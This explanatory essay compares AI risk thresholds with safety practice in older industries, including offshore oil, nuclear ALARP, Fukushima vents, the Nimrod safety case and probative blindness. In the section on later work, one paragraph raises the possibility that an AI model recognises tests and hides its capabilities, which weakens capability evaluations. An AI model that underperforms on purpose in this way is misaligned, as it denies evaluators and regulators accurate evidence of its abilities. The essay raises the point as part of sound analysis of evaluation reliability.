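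Another proposal is to attach a confidence level to every claim. Littlewood and Strigini said in 2011 that this was the main change they would make if they rewrote their paper. An assessor would give both a limit and the confidence that the system meets it, such as 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in a million. This leaves a 5% chance that the risk is higher. If the risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about 51 in a million. A regulator that sets a very low limit but accepts 95% confidence may therefore get much less protection than the limit suggests.

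Engineers disagree about whether to use probabilities for design faults. Littlewood and Strigini describe some colleagues who reject them as a temptation to self-delusion, and others who say regulators are right to certify aircraft software without proof that it fails no more than once in a billion hours, since nobody can provide that proof. Littlewood and Strigini reply that both sides are making claims about how often accidents will happen, and that probability is the natural way to compare those claims. If the evidence supports only a weaker claim, they would rather have society decide openly whether to accept a higher risk than have engineers stretch the evidence.

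*Big Bang, Low Bar* makes a similar case for rough numbers. The engineers who worried about the space shuttle Challenger before its fatal launch in 1986 had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Managers still had to decide whether to launch or wait.

### Koessler and colleagues' case for and against risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues give the fullest discussion of what to do with such uncertain numbers in AI policy. They argue for risk thresholds mainly because these limit harm to society directly. With a capability threshold, a company may restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless and overlook a dangerous one.

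A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let companies compare dangers. If a company sets its capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons separately, it may accept far more risk in one area than in the other without noticing. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk estimates would give this benefit even without a risk threshold.

The threshold commits a company to respond when an estimate exceeds it. Because the limit was fixed in advance, the company cannot easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The company can still choose its safeguards, so regulators don't have to write today's methods into rules that may soon be out of date. But regulators need a good deal of expertise to check the company's estimates, and may have to produce their own.

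Koessler and colleagues also consider four objections.

| Objection | Their response |
|---|---|
| Risk estimates are unreliable. There is little incident data, and companies and governments each hold only part of the relevant information | Improve the methods, collect data on near misses and small harms, and rely less on the estimates until they improve |
| AI, like electricity, has countless uses that developers cannot foresee or take responsibility for | Specify which harms count, for instance large-scale harm from a single event where no other company could be held accountable |
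| Companies will produce low estimates to pass | Have regulators verify the estimates, bring in outside assessors, or ask each assessor about only one step of the risk model |
| Setting a limit requires hard value judgements | Companies already make these judgements implicitly, so start the discussion early |

Unreliable estimates are the most serious of these problems, and Koessler and colleagues treat them as the main limitation. To counter low estimates, they propose that separate assessors each judge one stage of a biological attack, so that none can easily steer the total. But the assessors may miss connections between the stages, which could make the risk look too small.

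Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, whether companies apply the thresholds directly to a release or use them to set capability thresholds. If an estimate exceeds the limit, for example, the company might have to run deeper tests, perhaps with outside evaluators, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. When it sets capability thresholds, the company should also consider expert judgement and safe design principles, such as having backups and making systems fail safely. It could even keep a capability threshold that seems too lax given the risk estimates, if the model's abilities bring large benefits or it has good reason to distrust the estimates.

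This flexibility is sensible when estimates are poor, but it weakens part of the case for thresholds. A company that may set aside unreliable estimates can dismiss the alarming ones and keep the reassuring ones. It would be safer if an estimate above the limit blocked a release unless outside reviewers found a specific error, while an estimate below the limit was never enough to approve one. Risk models tend to leave out scenarios, which makes a low estimate less trustworthy than a high one. However, false alarms would delay some useful models under this rule.

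### Whether later work has changed the verdict

Research since 2024 has not made risk estimates reliable enough to base a release decision on. Even the detailed cyberattack models that Murray and colleagues built in 2025 are only illustrative. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues wrote that rigorous quantitative methods were still missing and listed validation as an open question. Ziosi and colleagues found no stable scientific consensus on managing frontier AI risk, which they attributed to the pace of technical change.

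Koessler and colleagues advised relying mainly on capability thresholds because they considered capability test results significantly less uncertain than risk estimates. That advice has become harder to defend. If a model can recognise a test and hide what it can do, a low score is weak evidence that it is below a capability threshold. Such concealment would also make risk estimates less reliable, because assessors base them partly on the same scores. A high score is more informative, because a model that completes a difficult attack in a well-designed test has shown that it can.

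## Does safety improvement stop once a target is met in older industries?

Older industries have often kept getting safer after meeting a target. In Norwegian offshore oil, incidents that could have led to a major accident fell by about 60% after 2000, even though companies had already used risk limits for about two decades. Progress then stalled, but the limits were probably not the main reason. The clearest evidence that a target can prevent an improvement is a single decision after the Fukushima accident, when US regulators rejected a safeguard partly because reactors already met the national safety goals.

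### The incentive argument

Suppose a company has to keep a risk below 1 in a million a year, and the risk is already 0.8 in a million. More safeguards would cost the company money, and much of the benefit would go to other people. If the limit is the only rule and the company cares only about its own costs, it will not reduce the risk further.

Norwegian offshore specialists have debated this problem for decades, calling their limits risk acceptance criteria. In *On the use of risk acceptance criteria in the offshore oil and gas industry*, Aven and Vinnem (2005) wrote that people in the industry commonly thought a risk analysis could not be meaningful without such criteria. The ALARP duty to keep reducing risk also applied in Norway, but the criteria played a more active role there than in Britain. Aven and Vinnem proposed a system without acceptance criteria, in which companies would choose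 safeguards by their cost-effectiveness in a broad sense.

In *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria*, a later presentation for the Norwegian regulator, Ersdal says companies do many risk analyses to compare a risk with the criteria even though the risk is clearly well within them. He calls this "trivial" verification. The analysts could have spent the time comparing designs or looking for improvements. Ersdal does not say how many analyses he means, so this is an informed observation rather than a measurement.

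Havtil's regulation *Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk* requires Norwegian operators to set their own criteria, so they help decide how strict the criteria are. Ersdal points out that a weak criterion is the right business choice, because an accident often costs society more than it costs the company. A company that sets its own limit can choose one it already meets, and AI developers that set their own thresholds can do the same.

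The regulator's review is not independent confirmation of the 2005 critique, because Ersdal drew on reports by two consultancies and Vinnem is affiliated with one of them.

### What ALARP adds

A worked example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Ten thousand people each face a risk of death of 8 in 10 million a year, which is under a target of 1 in a million. A safety measure that costs £1 million would cut the risk to 2 in 10 million for 30 years. The number of expected deaths it prevents is

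(0.0000008 − 0.0000002) × 10,000 people × 30 years = 0.18.

The target does not require the measure. ALARP might, depending on what counts as a grossly excessive cost. Suppose a prevented death is worth £2 million and a cost is grossly excessive when it is more than three times the benefit. The operator must then spend up to

0.18 × £2 million × 3 = £1.08 million.

| Rule | Most the operator must spend | Is the £1 million measure required? |
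|---|---|---|
| Target of 1 in a million | Nothing | No |
| Ordinary cost-benefit test | £360,000 | No |
| ALARP with a factor of 3 | £1.08 million | Yes |
| ALARP with a factor of 3, future benefits discounted by 3.5% a year | £660,000 | No |

The last row shows how easily an operator can avoid an ALARP duty. Discounting treats a death prevented in 20 years as worth less than one prevented today, and here any rate above about 0.5% a year justifies rejecting the measure. Ersdal makes a similar complaint about ALARP in Norway, where companies often justify their decisions with cost-benefit analyses and expected present value calculations. He thinks this shifts attention from protection to measures that promote growth.

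ALARP also depends on somebody wanting to find good measures. An inspector can confirm that a target is met by checking one calculation, but to check ALARP the inspector has to know what else the operator could have done. Nobody will calculate whether the £1 million measure is required unless somebody proposes it. Ersdal concludes that ALARP rarely works as intended unless the regulator also oversees how companies look for improvements.

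Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), an optional safeguard can become a required one when its price falls. *Maintenance of the Safety Case*, a book chapter, gives the example of using several remote-controlled robots to detect poisonous air, which may once have been far too expensive but could become much cheaper. A company that already meets a fixed target would not have to add the robots even if their price fell.

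The number of people exposed matters even more. If all 8 billion people faced the same risk, the same cut would prevent 4,800 expected deaths a year, and with the values above, ALARP would justify spending up to £28.8 billion a year on it. The target would still not require the cut, because it limits each person's risk regardless of how many people share it.

### The slowdown in Norwegian offshore oil

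Norway has unusually good data for testing the incentive argument. Since 2001, its oil and gas regulator has published yearly figures on accidents, injuries and "precursor events" that could lead to a major accident, such as gas leaks and ships on a collision course. *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas* (Vinnem, 2025) reviews the project's first 25 years.

| Indicator | Just after 2000 | About 2013 to 2022 | 2023 |
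|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor events a year | About 100 | Just under 40 | 26 |
| Larger oil and gas leaks a year | About 40 | 5 to 10 | 4 |

Serious injuries also fell from around 50 a year to 23 in 2012, and after that their rate per hour worked stayed roughly level. It is too early to tell whether the 2023 drop in precursor events and leaks will last.

Vinnem sees a growing attitude among operators that "good enough is good enough". In his clearest example, companies assessing a new installation now often reuse the risk assessment of an older, already accepted one. This fits the incentive argument well, because a design that passed once should pass again, so the company has little reason to look for a better one.

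Companies had acceptance criteria both when safety was improving and when it stalled, so the criteria alone cannot explain why it stalled. Serious injuries levelled off at about the same time as leaks, although the regulation on acceptance criteria covers major accidents and pollution, not ordinary workplace injuries. This suggests that both levelled off because of something that affected the whole industry.

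The most obvious possible cause of the slowdown is the fall in oil prices. Vinnem dates the fall to 2013 and 2014 and says the price dropped from over $100 a barrel to around $20. Suppliers had to renegotiate their contracts, and a 2023 study by the consultancy Safetec concluded that the worse terms would increase risks to workers. Vinnem thinks a link between prices and safety is quite likely but says nobody has established one. The regulator also took on offshore wind and carbon storage during this period, and funding for safety research shrank. Some slowing was probably inevitable as well, because the industry had already cut its larger leaks from about 40 a year to six and had fewer easy improvements left.

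Norway also shows the limits of replacing a target with a duty to improve. Its operators have had a legal duty of continuous improvement for nearly 25 years, but safety still stalled for ten of those years.

### Filtered vents after Fukushima

In a severe reactor accident, operators may need to release steam and gas through a vent to stop the containment building from bursting. An engineer quoted in Power Magazine said that delays and difficulties in opening the vents led to hydrogen explosions at Fukushima in 2011. A filter on the vent can remove much of the radioactive material before it reaches the air. The filter protects the plant's neighbours but does not increase the plant's electricity output, so the owner has little commercial reason to buy one.

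The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, ordered better vents in 2012 for reactors similar in design to those at Fukushima. That November its staff recommended filters as well. They acknowledged that the calculated costs exceeded the benefits, but thought factors they could not quantify justified the expense. In March 2013, the commissioners declined to order filters and asked for more analysis. Common Dreams (2013), which published a campaign group's statement on the vote, reported that only the chair, Allison Macfarlane, had supported the staff's recommendation. The commissioners did order vents that would keep working after the reactor core had begun to melt.

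Two years later, the staff dropped their recommendation. NRC's *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (2015) explains that a new requirement of this kind must bring a "substantial" safety improvement, with benefits that justify its cost. The staff measured "substantial" against the NRC's safety goals, which limit a neighbour's risk of death to a small fraction of the risk from other causes. Even without filters, the risk of fatal cancer was less than a tenth of the limit, and the staff found no risk of early death in any case they analysed. Filters could reduce the harm from an accident, but they did not count as a substantial improvement because the risk was already below the limits.

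In August 2015, the commissioners voted 3–1 against even asking for public comment on the question, according to the office of Senator Markey (2015), who supported filters.

This is direct evidence that a target can work against further improvement, because the staff gave the safety goals as their reason. But filters also failed the cost test, so the NRC might have rejected them without any goals. Slides by NRC staff give the figures for one plant, from which the last column follows by subtraction:

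| | Improved vent | Improved vent with filter | Added by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.0 million | $16.1 million | $14.1 million |
| Benefit if core damage has a yearly chance of 1 in 50,000 | $0.9 million | $1.6 million | $0.7 million |
| Benefit if core damage has a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 | $9.4 million | $16.5 million | $7.1 million |

At the higher chance of core damage, the benefits of the vent and filter together just cover their cost, but the filter alone still costs twice as much as it is worth. With the factor of three from the earlier example, ALARP would require the filter at the higher chance, where the spending limit is about $21 million, but not at the lower one, where it is about $2 million. The United States has had one core melt in just under 5,000 reactor-years, which fits the higher chance, but a single accident at a reactor of another design is weak evidence.

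In addition, the safety goals cover only an individual's risk of death, whereas filters would also reduce the area of contaminated land and the number of people who have to stay away from their homes for a long time. The staff acknowledged these advantages. Their analysis did not cover sabotage or terrorism.

Most countries with such reactors went further and required filters at most of their plants. The NRC staff wrote that these countries seemed to consider it enough that filters would help in a severe accident, however unlikely. This comparison supports the claim that the American goals held back an improvement, although countries also differ in how many people live near their reactors and how voters see nuclear power.

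Even in the United States, safety work continued after the plants had met the goals. The NRC ordered the improved vents even though, at the lower chance of core damage, their calculated benefit was less than half their cost. Operators also planned to add equipment for pumping in water from outside to cool a melted core. The NRC staff considered this worthwhile and wanted to require it permanently, since it would add little to the cost of work already under way. The goals made expensive safeguards harder to justify but did not prevent cheaper ones.

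### A duty that continues below the limit

British nuclear regulation tries to avoid this problem by requiring operators to keep reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable (ALARP), even after a target is met. Inspectors normally turn their attention elsewhere once a risk is below the lower line, long known as the basic safety objective, but the operator's duty continues.

The objective is usually far below the legal-sounding "limit" above it. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists the figures for radiation doses outside a plant after a fault, in millisieverts, a unit of radiation dose:

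| How often the fault is expected | Limit | Objective | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than once in 1,000 years | 1 | 0.01 | 100-fold |
| Once in 1,000 to 10,000 years | 10 | 0.01 | 1,000-fold |
| Less than once in 10,000 years | 100 | 0.01 | 10,000-fold |

An operator that has just met the limit for a rare fault can therefore expect inspectors to keep asking for improvements until the dose is 10,000 times lower. Below the objective, the pressure to improve comes mostly from the operator's sense of duty and the possibility of prosecution after an accident. The people in the worked example face a risk of 8 in 10 million, below the British lower line of 1 in a million for a member of the public. ALARP would require the £1 million measure, but an inspector would probably never ask about it. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams, likewise applies ALARP at every level of risk.

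For 50 years, American hospitals, universities and nuclear plants have had to keep radiation doses below a fixed limit and also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), Fortune (2026) reports. Advisers to the NRC said in slides that effective ALARA programmes, which inspectors check, bring doses below the limit (NRC, 2012). They saw this as a reason not to tighten the limit itself, and said a tighter limit could interfere with activities that have real safety benefits.

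Radiation dose limits have hardly changed. Committee to Bridge the Gap (2026), a campaign group, points out that the limit for the public is 35 years old and the limit for workers is about two-thirds of a century old, even though scientists now consider radiation more harmful than they did then. A fixed limit does not tighten when the evidence changes, so any pressure to reduce doses further had to come from something other than the limit.

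In July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed replacing ALARA with a graded approach while keeping the dose limits for workers and the public. Its chairman denied that this would lower the standard for safety. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), existing licence holders could keep their current programmes. The proposal responded to a presidential order that, according to the law firm Pillsbury, directed the NRC to consider "determinate radiation limits". The Energy Department had already dropped ALARA in January without a direct replacement, partly to reduce economic burdens.

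If the rule takes effect, it could provide the best test so far of the incentive argument. Researchers could check whether doses rise at sites that drop their ALARA programmes but stay level at sites that keep them. They would have to account for the fact that the sites that drop ALARA may have been less careful to begin with.

### Why very safe systems may stop improving anyway

An industry can also stop improving for reasons unrelated to any target. In 2001, the French safety researcher René Amalberti described the paradoxes of transport systems that are almost totally safe. He argued, among other things, that people learn from errors and so have less to learn from when errors are rare. Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, explored his ideas with 50 years of data from Norwegian railways.

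Accidents per train-kilometre on the railways fell by more than 80% between 1962 and 2011. By the end of that period, the model Elvik and Voll fitted to the data predicted only about one fatal train accident every six years, excluding those at level crossings. At that rate, there is an 18% chance of a decade without one. If a new safeguard halved the risk, the chance would rise to 43%. A decade without a fatal accident would therefore be weak evidence that the safeguard had worked, and managers could easily lose interest in paying for the next one.

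Railway managers tried to make up for the lack of accidents by collecting reports of smaller incidents. The number of reports grew from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011. The increase could mean that hazards were getting out of control, that staff were noticing more of them, or that staff had become more willing to report. Elvik and Voll could not tell which explanation was right, or whether the railways had stopped getting safer.

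People may also become less careful when they trust the safeguards. Norwegian trains passed a stop signal nearly 700 times a year between 2006 and 2011, mostly because of faulty or late signals, and none of these events led to a collision. One driver told researchers that he sometimes let the automatic brakes stop the train. At a freight yard in Oslo that had gone almost 40 years without a serious accident, staff did not know of a rule to apply the parking brake to trains left for more than four hours. In 2010 an operator there released the track brake by mistake, and a line of empty container wagons ran away towards the harbour.

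None of this depends on the railways having already met a target. Norway's official aim for transport is that nobody should be killed or permanently injured, which no railway can exceed. A slowdown in an industry that meets its target is therefore weak evidence that the target caused it, because success alone may have the same effect. On Amalberti's account, a system that gets no new safeguards may become less safe if people gradually rely more on the existing ones.

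### Airlines as a possible counterexample

Air travel seems to contradict the incentive argument. The US limit on catastrophic failures of aircraft systems has stayed about the same for decades, yet flying has kept getting safer. *Safety in Transport* (Savage, 2010) found that risks had fallen by at least half in every mode of transport over the previous 50 years.

This shows that a fixed limit need not prevent progress, but aviation is a poor test of whether improvement continues once a target is met. The limit applies to failures of an aircraft's systems, not to human error or an airline's accident rate, so an airline that improved its training was not going beyond a target it had already met. The 50 years Savage covers also began about two decades before the FAA adopted the limit.

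Other forms of transport also became safer, including cars, which have no comparable limit on fatal failures. Aviation's numerical limit therefore probably explains only part of why flying became safer. Airlines have their own reasons to make flying safer than the limit requires, since a crash kills customers, destroys an expensive aircraft and frightens passengers away. An industry whose accidents mostly harm outsiders has less reason to keep improving safety once it complies with the rules.

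### When it makes sense to stop

Stopping at a target can be the right decision if the money would save more lives elsewhere. The £1 million measure in the worked example prevents 0.18 expected deaths, at about £5.6 million per death prevented. If a road-safety scheme could prevent a death for £2 million, the same £1 million would prevent 0.5 deaths, almost three times as many. ALARP still requires the less effective measure because it is designed to make operators spend more than the benefit is worth.

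Aven and Vinnem's preference for cost-effectiveness supports the same conclusion, and it counts against both strict limits and endless improvement. Ersdal warns that a company with a limited safety budget may cut other safeguards to meet a criterion, which can reduce safety overall. For example, a company might spend its budget bringing one small risk below the limit and leave a larger one unaddressed because no criterion covers it.

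This defence depends on how the savings are spent. A health service with a fixed budget can use savings from one treatment to fund another. But a reactor owner that doesn't buy a $14 million filter has no duty to spend the money on road safety, and its shareholders may keep it. Fairness is also a concern, because people living near the reactor would bear the extra risk while drivers elsewhere got the benefit.

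The defence is also weaker when very many people share a risk. If the £1 million measure protected 8 billion people instead of 10,000, it would prevent 144,000 expected deaths over 30 years, at about £7 per death. Hardly any other use of the money could do as much good, even though each person's risk would already be below the target.

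## Do safety cases and periodic reviews in older industries become repetitive?

Some safety cases and reviews do become repetitive. In 2005 the manufacturer of a British military aircraft finished a safety case that largely repeated the general belief that the type was safe, and 18 months later one of the aircraft exploded in flight. Nobody knows how common such reviews are, because researchers mostly study the ones that came before accidents. Repetition is not inevitable. Nuclear operators in many countries compare old plants with current standards every ten years, and this has led to expensive upgrades.

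### How people can repeat a review without learning anything

Managers who read "no serious problems found" can't tell from that result how likely the reviewers were to notice a serious problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a type of aircraft has a serious hidden fault, and reviewers look for one and find nothing. If they would notice such a fault 80% of the time, the chance that it exists falls to about 2%. If they would notice it only 5% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9.5%.

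A second team that starts afresh and is as good as the better of these teams would reduce the 2% chance to about 0.4%. If the second team copies the first team's analysis, it will miss whatever the first team missed, so the chance will stay at 2% even after ten such reviews.

Copying also gets riskier with time. *Maintenance of the Safety Case* estimates that a safety case nobody uses stays valid for perhaps a year. Key staff then leave, engineers make small modifications, and people start using the equipment differently. According to the chapter, an outdated safety case is worse than none, because people without one at least believe there are risks.

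### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod MR2 was a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft built in the 1960s. On 2 September 2006, one of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the Nimrod disaster. He published his Nimrod Review in 2009 and went over its lessons for nuclear engineers in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Leaking fuel had touched a pipe at about 400 degrees. Poor design and later modifications meant this could have happened at any time. *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a summary by the consultancy Risktec, traces the design flaws to 1969, 1979 and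 1989. The aircraft had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without a disaster, and people came to treat the leaks as normal.

The safety case should have exposed this danger. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with a Ministry of Defence project team, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. According to passages from the review in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books), the work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. About 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or not properly dealt with when the ministry signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint presentation. The safety case did not cover the missing fire suppression, although fuel and a very hot pipe were close together in that part of the aircraft.

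The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base were the people most likely to know about the leaks, but none of them contributed to the safety case, and very few knew that it existed.

The writers also assumed the aircraft was safe instead of asking whether it was. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) quotes the review's finding that those involved began "believing the Nimrod type was safe". They saw the work as a chance to document the organisation's existing confidence. Haddon-Cave found the same habit in other military safety cases for old equipment. Their writers used decades-old design documents and described the aircraft as designed, ignoring its age. They gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and some padded the documents to justify their invoices.

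Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. He made this judgement in hindsight, but it is plausible because the danger did not depend on unknown physics or rare coincidence. The safety case was only one of seven steps he identified as leading to the accident. Others included heavier use of ageing aircraft and cuts at the ministry.

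Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but having the armed forces and their regulator write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one short safety case for its whole life and one risk register. He wanted to rename the document a "Risk Case", defined as reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), so that writers would not begin by assuming safety.

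The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to his statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), and agreed to create an independent military airworthiness authority. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* says that the ministry reviewed and rejected his proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases". Rae and Alexander think the renaming would have caused confusion, but agree with Haddon-Cave that the purpose of the work affects what people find. The Military Aviation Authority's current manual, *MASSC*, has a chapter on the mistakes made in the Nimrod safety case.

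### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the problem comes from the purpose of a safety case as well as from bad practice. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People who set out to make that argument tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's.

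Other specialists partly agree. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. But other ways of approving a system, which are the relevant comparison, may be just as biased. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers says he knew companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to regulators who require safety cases. He saw no systematic difference in how the two groups of assessors approached them. This is one person's experience, but the Boeing and space shuttle examples below also suggest that confirmation bias is common outside safety-case regimes.

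Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review of her paper, objects to this claim and to how heavily she relies on the Nimrod. A simple comparison of industries is weak evidence because regulators tend to demand safety cases where the work is already dangerous, so a high accident rate may be the reason for the safety cases and not their result. Britain, for example, introduced offshore safety cases because an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform had killed 167 people in 1988.

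### Do safety-case regimes reduce accidents?

No rigorous study has shown whether safety cases and periodic reviews become repetitive. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, although all three work at the University of York, where much of the method was developed. The main study they found, from 2017, relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own work. They describe accounts of large projects that used safety cases successfully as "little more than detailed anecdotes". Sujan and colleagues (2016) also cite work that found little evidence that safety cases are an effective regulatory tool.

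A good experiment on safety cases would be hard to run. Researchers would want two similar teams to develop the same system, one with a safety case and one without, but no company is likely to pay for a large project twice. Few safety cases are public, and companies are reluctant to share data. Habli and colleagues also point out that a safety case is very unlikely to have no effect, because the money for it probably comes from other safety work. They would therefore compare safety cases with the best alternative use of that money, such as following detailed technical standards.

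The alternative may also suit some regulators better. *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, another post on the mailing list, said that American agencies had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 offshore installations. Each safety case makes a different argument, so inspectors need time and expertise to challenge it. Without both, they may do little more than confirm that the document exists.

### Probative blindness

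Rae and Alexander study individual safety activities instead of whole regimes. They use "probative blindness" for an activity that gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what it tells them about real problems. The term applies only when people carried out the activity, expected to learn about safety from it, and came away with their beliefs unchanged. It excludes a test that nobody ran and a test that alarmed managers who then failed to act.

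They looked for examples in official reports on four well-known disasters and near-disasters.

| Event | Safety activity | What people concluded | What the investigations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia space shuttle, 2003 | Calculation for an earlier flight | A 99% chance that no foam would break off a particular part of the fuel tank | About a 10% chance that it would |
| Australian home insulation programme, 2009–10 | Workshops to list the risks | No entry for training or workplace safety in the final list | Four installers died, three of them by electrocution |
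| Deepwater Horizon oil rig, 2010 | Pressure tests of the cement in the well | The cement was holding | Pressure had risen during the tests, and the crew had explained it away |
| Boeing 787 batteries, 2013 | Analysis of the electrical system | Less than one smoking battery cell in 10 billion flight-hours | Two incidents in the first 52,000 hours |

If the Boeing figure had been right, the chance of even one incident in 52,000 hours would have been about 1 in 190,000. The error began when the battery maker drove a nail through a cell to cause a short circuit. It concluded from this test, the only one it had documented, that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. It had not tested at the highest operating temperature or with the final battery design. Its customer Thales used the result in a calculation, Boeing accepted the calculation, and the FAA accepted Boeing's analysis, so all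 these approvals rested on the same inadequate test.

The shuttle programme is the clearest example of reviewers carrying an old conclusion forward. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on several flights. Before Columbia's last flight, reviewers relied partly on the review for the previous flight, which had used a hazard report from a much earlier one. That report seems to have been little more than a log entry listing the risk as acceptable. By then the shuttles had flown 111 successful missions, so reviewers began each review with more confidence than the last, although nobody had solved the foam problem. Foam hit Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth.

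The Australian programme's risk assessment left out a danger that officials already knew about. Industry representatives had told them about deaths in New Zealand involving foil insulation, but after the officials held risk workshops and hired consultants, the final list of risks omitted workplace safety. The consultants later said they had only run the process and were not experts in the risks. The officials said the same about themselves, and had thought the consultants were the experts.

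Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that make probative blindness more likely. They include a strong prior belief in safety, a shift from finding dangers to complying with rules, and a lack of time or money to fix what reviewers find. Another is that people count a review as successful if it finds no problems. A numerical target can contribute to this if analysts treat it as the answer they have to reach.

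The study cannot show how common the problem is. Rae and Alexander chose accidents whose official accounts already emphasized mistaken beliefs, and they accepted the investigators' explanations of the causes. Reviews that found a fault and prevented an accident would not appear in such a sample. Rae and Alexander present the seven conditions as cautious hypotheses and want researchers to study ordinary safety work, for example by checking how often it leads to significant changes in design or operation.

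A review that changes nobody's mind can still be good, because sometimes the system is safe. Its quality depends on whether the reviewers would have noticed if the system were unsafe.

### Ten-yearly nuclear reviews

Nuclear power has a type of review that should be harder to repeat mechanically. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) 2013 guidance recommends that operators review each plant about every ten years. It divides the work into 14 "safety factors", including the design, the actual condition of equipment, ageing, hazards such as floods, lessons from other plants, staff and emergency planning.

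For each factor, the operator compares the plant with current standards and practices and with the rules it was built under. It considers all the shortfalls together and proposes improvements with a timetable. Ten years is long enough for standards, scientific knowledge and the plant's surroundings to change, and for many small modifications to add up. An operator that repeated its previous answers would be comparing the plant with outdated standards.

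An old plant does not have to match a new one in every respect. The operator can leave a shortfall in place if fixing it would not be reasonably practicable, so how much the operator fixes depends on how hard the regulator presses.

France's periodic reviews are demanding. Every ten years, the law requires the operator, EDF, to check that a reactor still meets its own rules and then to reassess it against newer ones. In 2011 the French regulator allowed the older reactor at Fessenheim to run for another ten years on condition that EDF thicken the concrete floor beneath it by mid-2013, so that a molten core would take longer to reach the ground. EDF did the work, and the plant closed permanently in 2020.

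The fourth round of reviews covers 32 reactors that mostly started up between the late 1970s and the late 1980s, and aims to bring them closer to the safety level of the EPR, a much newer design. In 2021 the regulator set the conditions for running them beyond 40 years. EDF has to add ways to spread out and cool a molten core on the floor under the reactor, and to remove heat from the containment building without releasing gas. The original designers had not planned for a molten core in this way.

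These upgrades show that periodic reviews can lead to real changes in very old equipment. Reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to measure how many the reviews prevent. Fukushima prompted some of the French upgrades as much as the ten-year timetable did, and EDF completes part of the work several years after the review.

The United States does not require these reviews. The NRC initially licenses a reactor for 40 years and can renew the licence for 20 years at a time, but its renewal review concentrates on ageing and mostly does not revisit the original design rules. The NRC argues that a ten-yearly review would duplicate its existing work, because it inspects plants continuously, studies incidents and can order improvements whenever it finds a problem.

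After the Fukushima accident, an NRC task force recommended that American operators reconfirm their earthquake and flood hazards every ten years. The NRC made them do it once. At many sites the new flood estimate was worse than the plant's designers had allowed for, which suggests that continuous oversight had missed something a full reassessment could find. The NRC still decided against requiring reassessments every ten years and set up a process for its staff to assess new information as it appears. American plants have had major upgrades without periodic reviews, such as the portable pumps and generators that the NRC ordered in 2012, but it took the accident in Japan to prompt that order.

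### What makes a review productive

Holding reviews at fixed intervals is not enough to make them useful. Japan also had ten-yearly reviews before 2011, and its regulator approved another ten years of operation for the oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi about a month before the tsunami. In its 2015 report on the accident, the IAEA found that Japan's rules were not fully in line with international practice on periodic reviews and on re-evaluating hazards. A review every ten years gives little protection against a tsunami if nobody re-estimates how high a wave could be. The French reviews are more useful mainly because the standard keeps rising and the regulator requires specific improvements for further operation.

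People who run the equipment also have to take part. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard many of the complaints that Haddon-Cave later made about the Nimrod. A railway inspector told him that safety cases written by outside consultants were "completely ineffective", while senior executives said their employees' contributions had been surprisingly valuable. A former inspector complained that auditors checked paperwork instead of what was happening in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

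Reviewers can protect themselves against wishful thinking by deciding beforehand what result would count as a failure. The crew of Deepwater Horizon should have passed the cement only if the pressure stayed down. When it rose, they thought of a reason to distrust the measurement and changed the test. An organisation can also ask someone to argue that the system is unsafe, then check how much of that argument it can rebut using the safety case. Tim Kelly, a York specialist whom Haddon-Cave quotes, warned that people with the skills to challenge a safety case are too often missing. The people who do challenge it also need a fair hearing. NASA managers expected engineers to prove that the foam was dangerous, when the engineers should have been able to ask for proof that it was safe.

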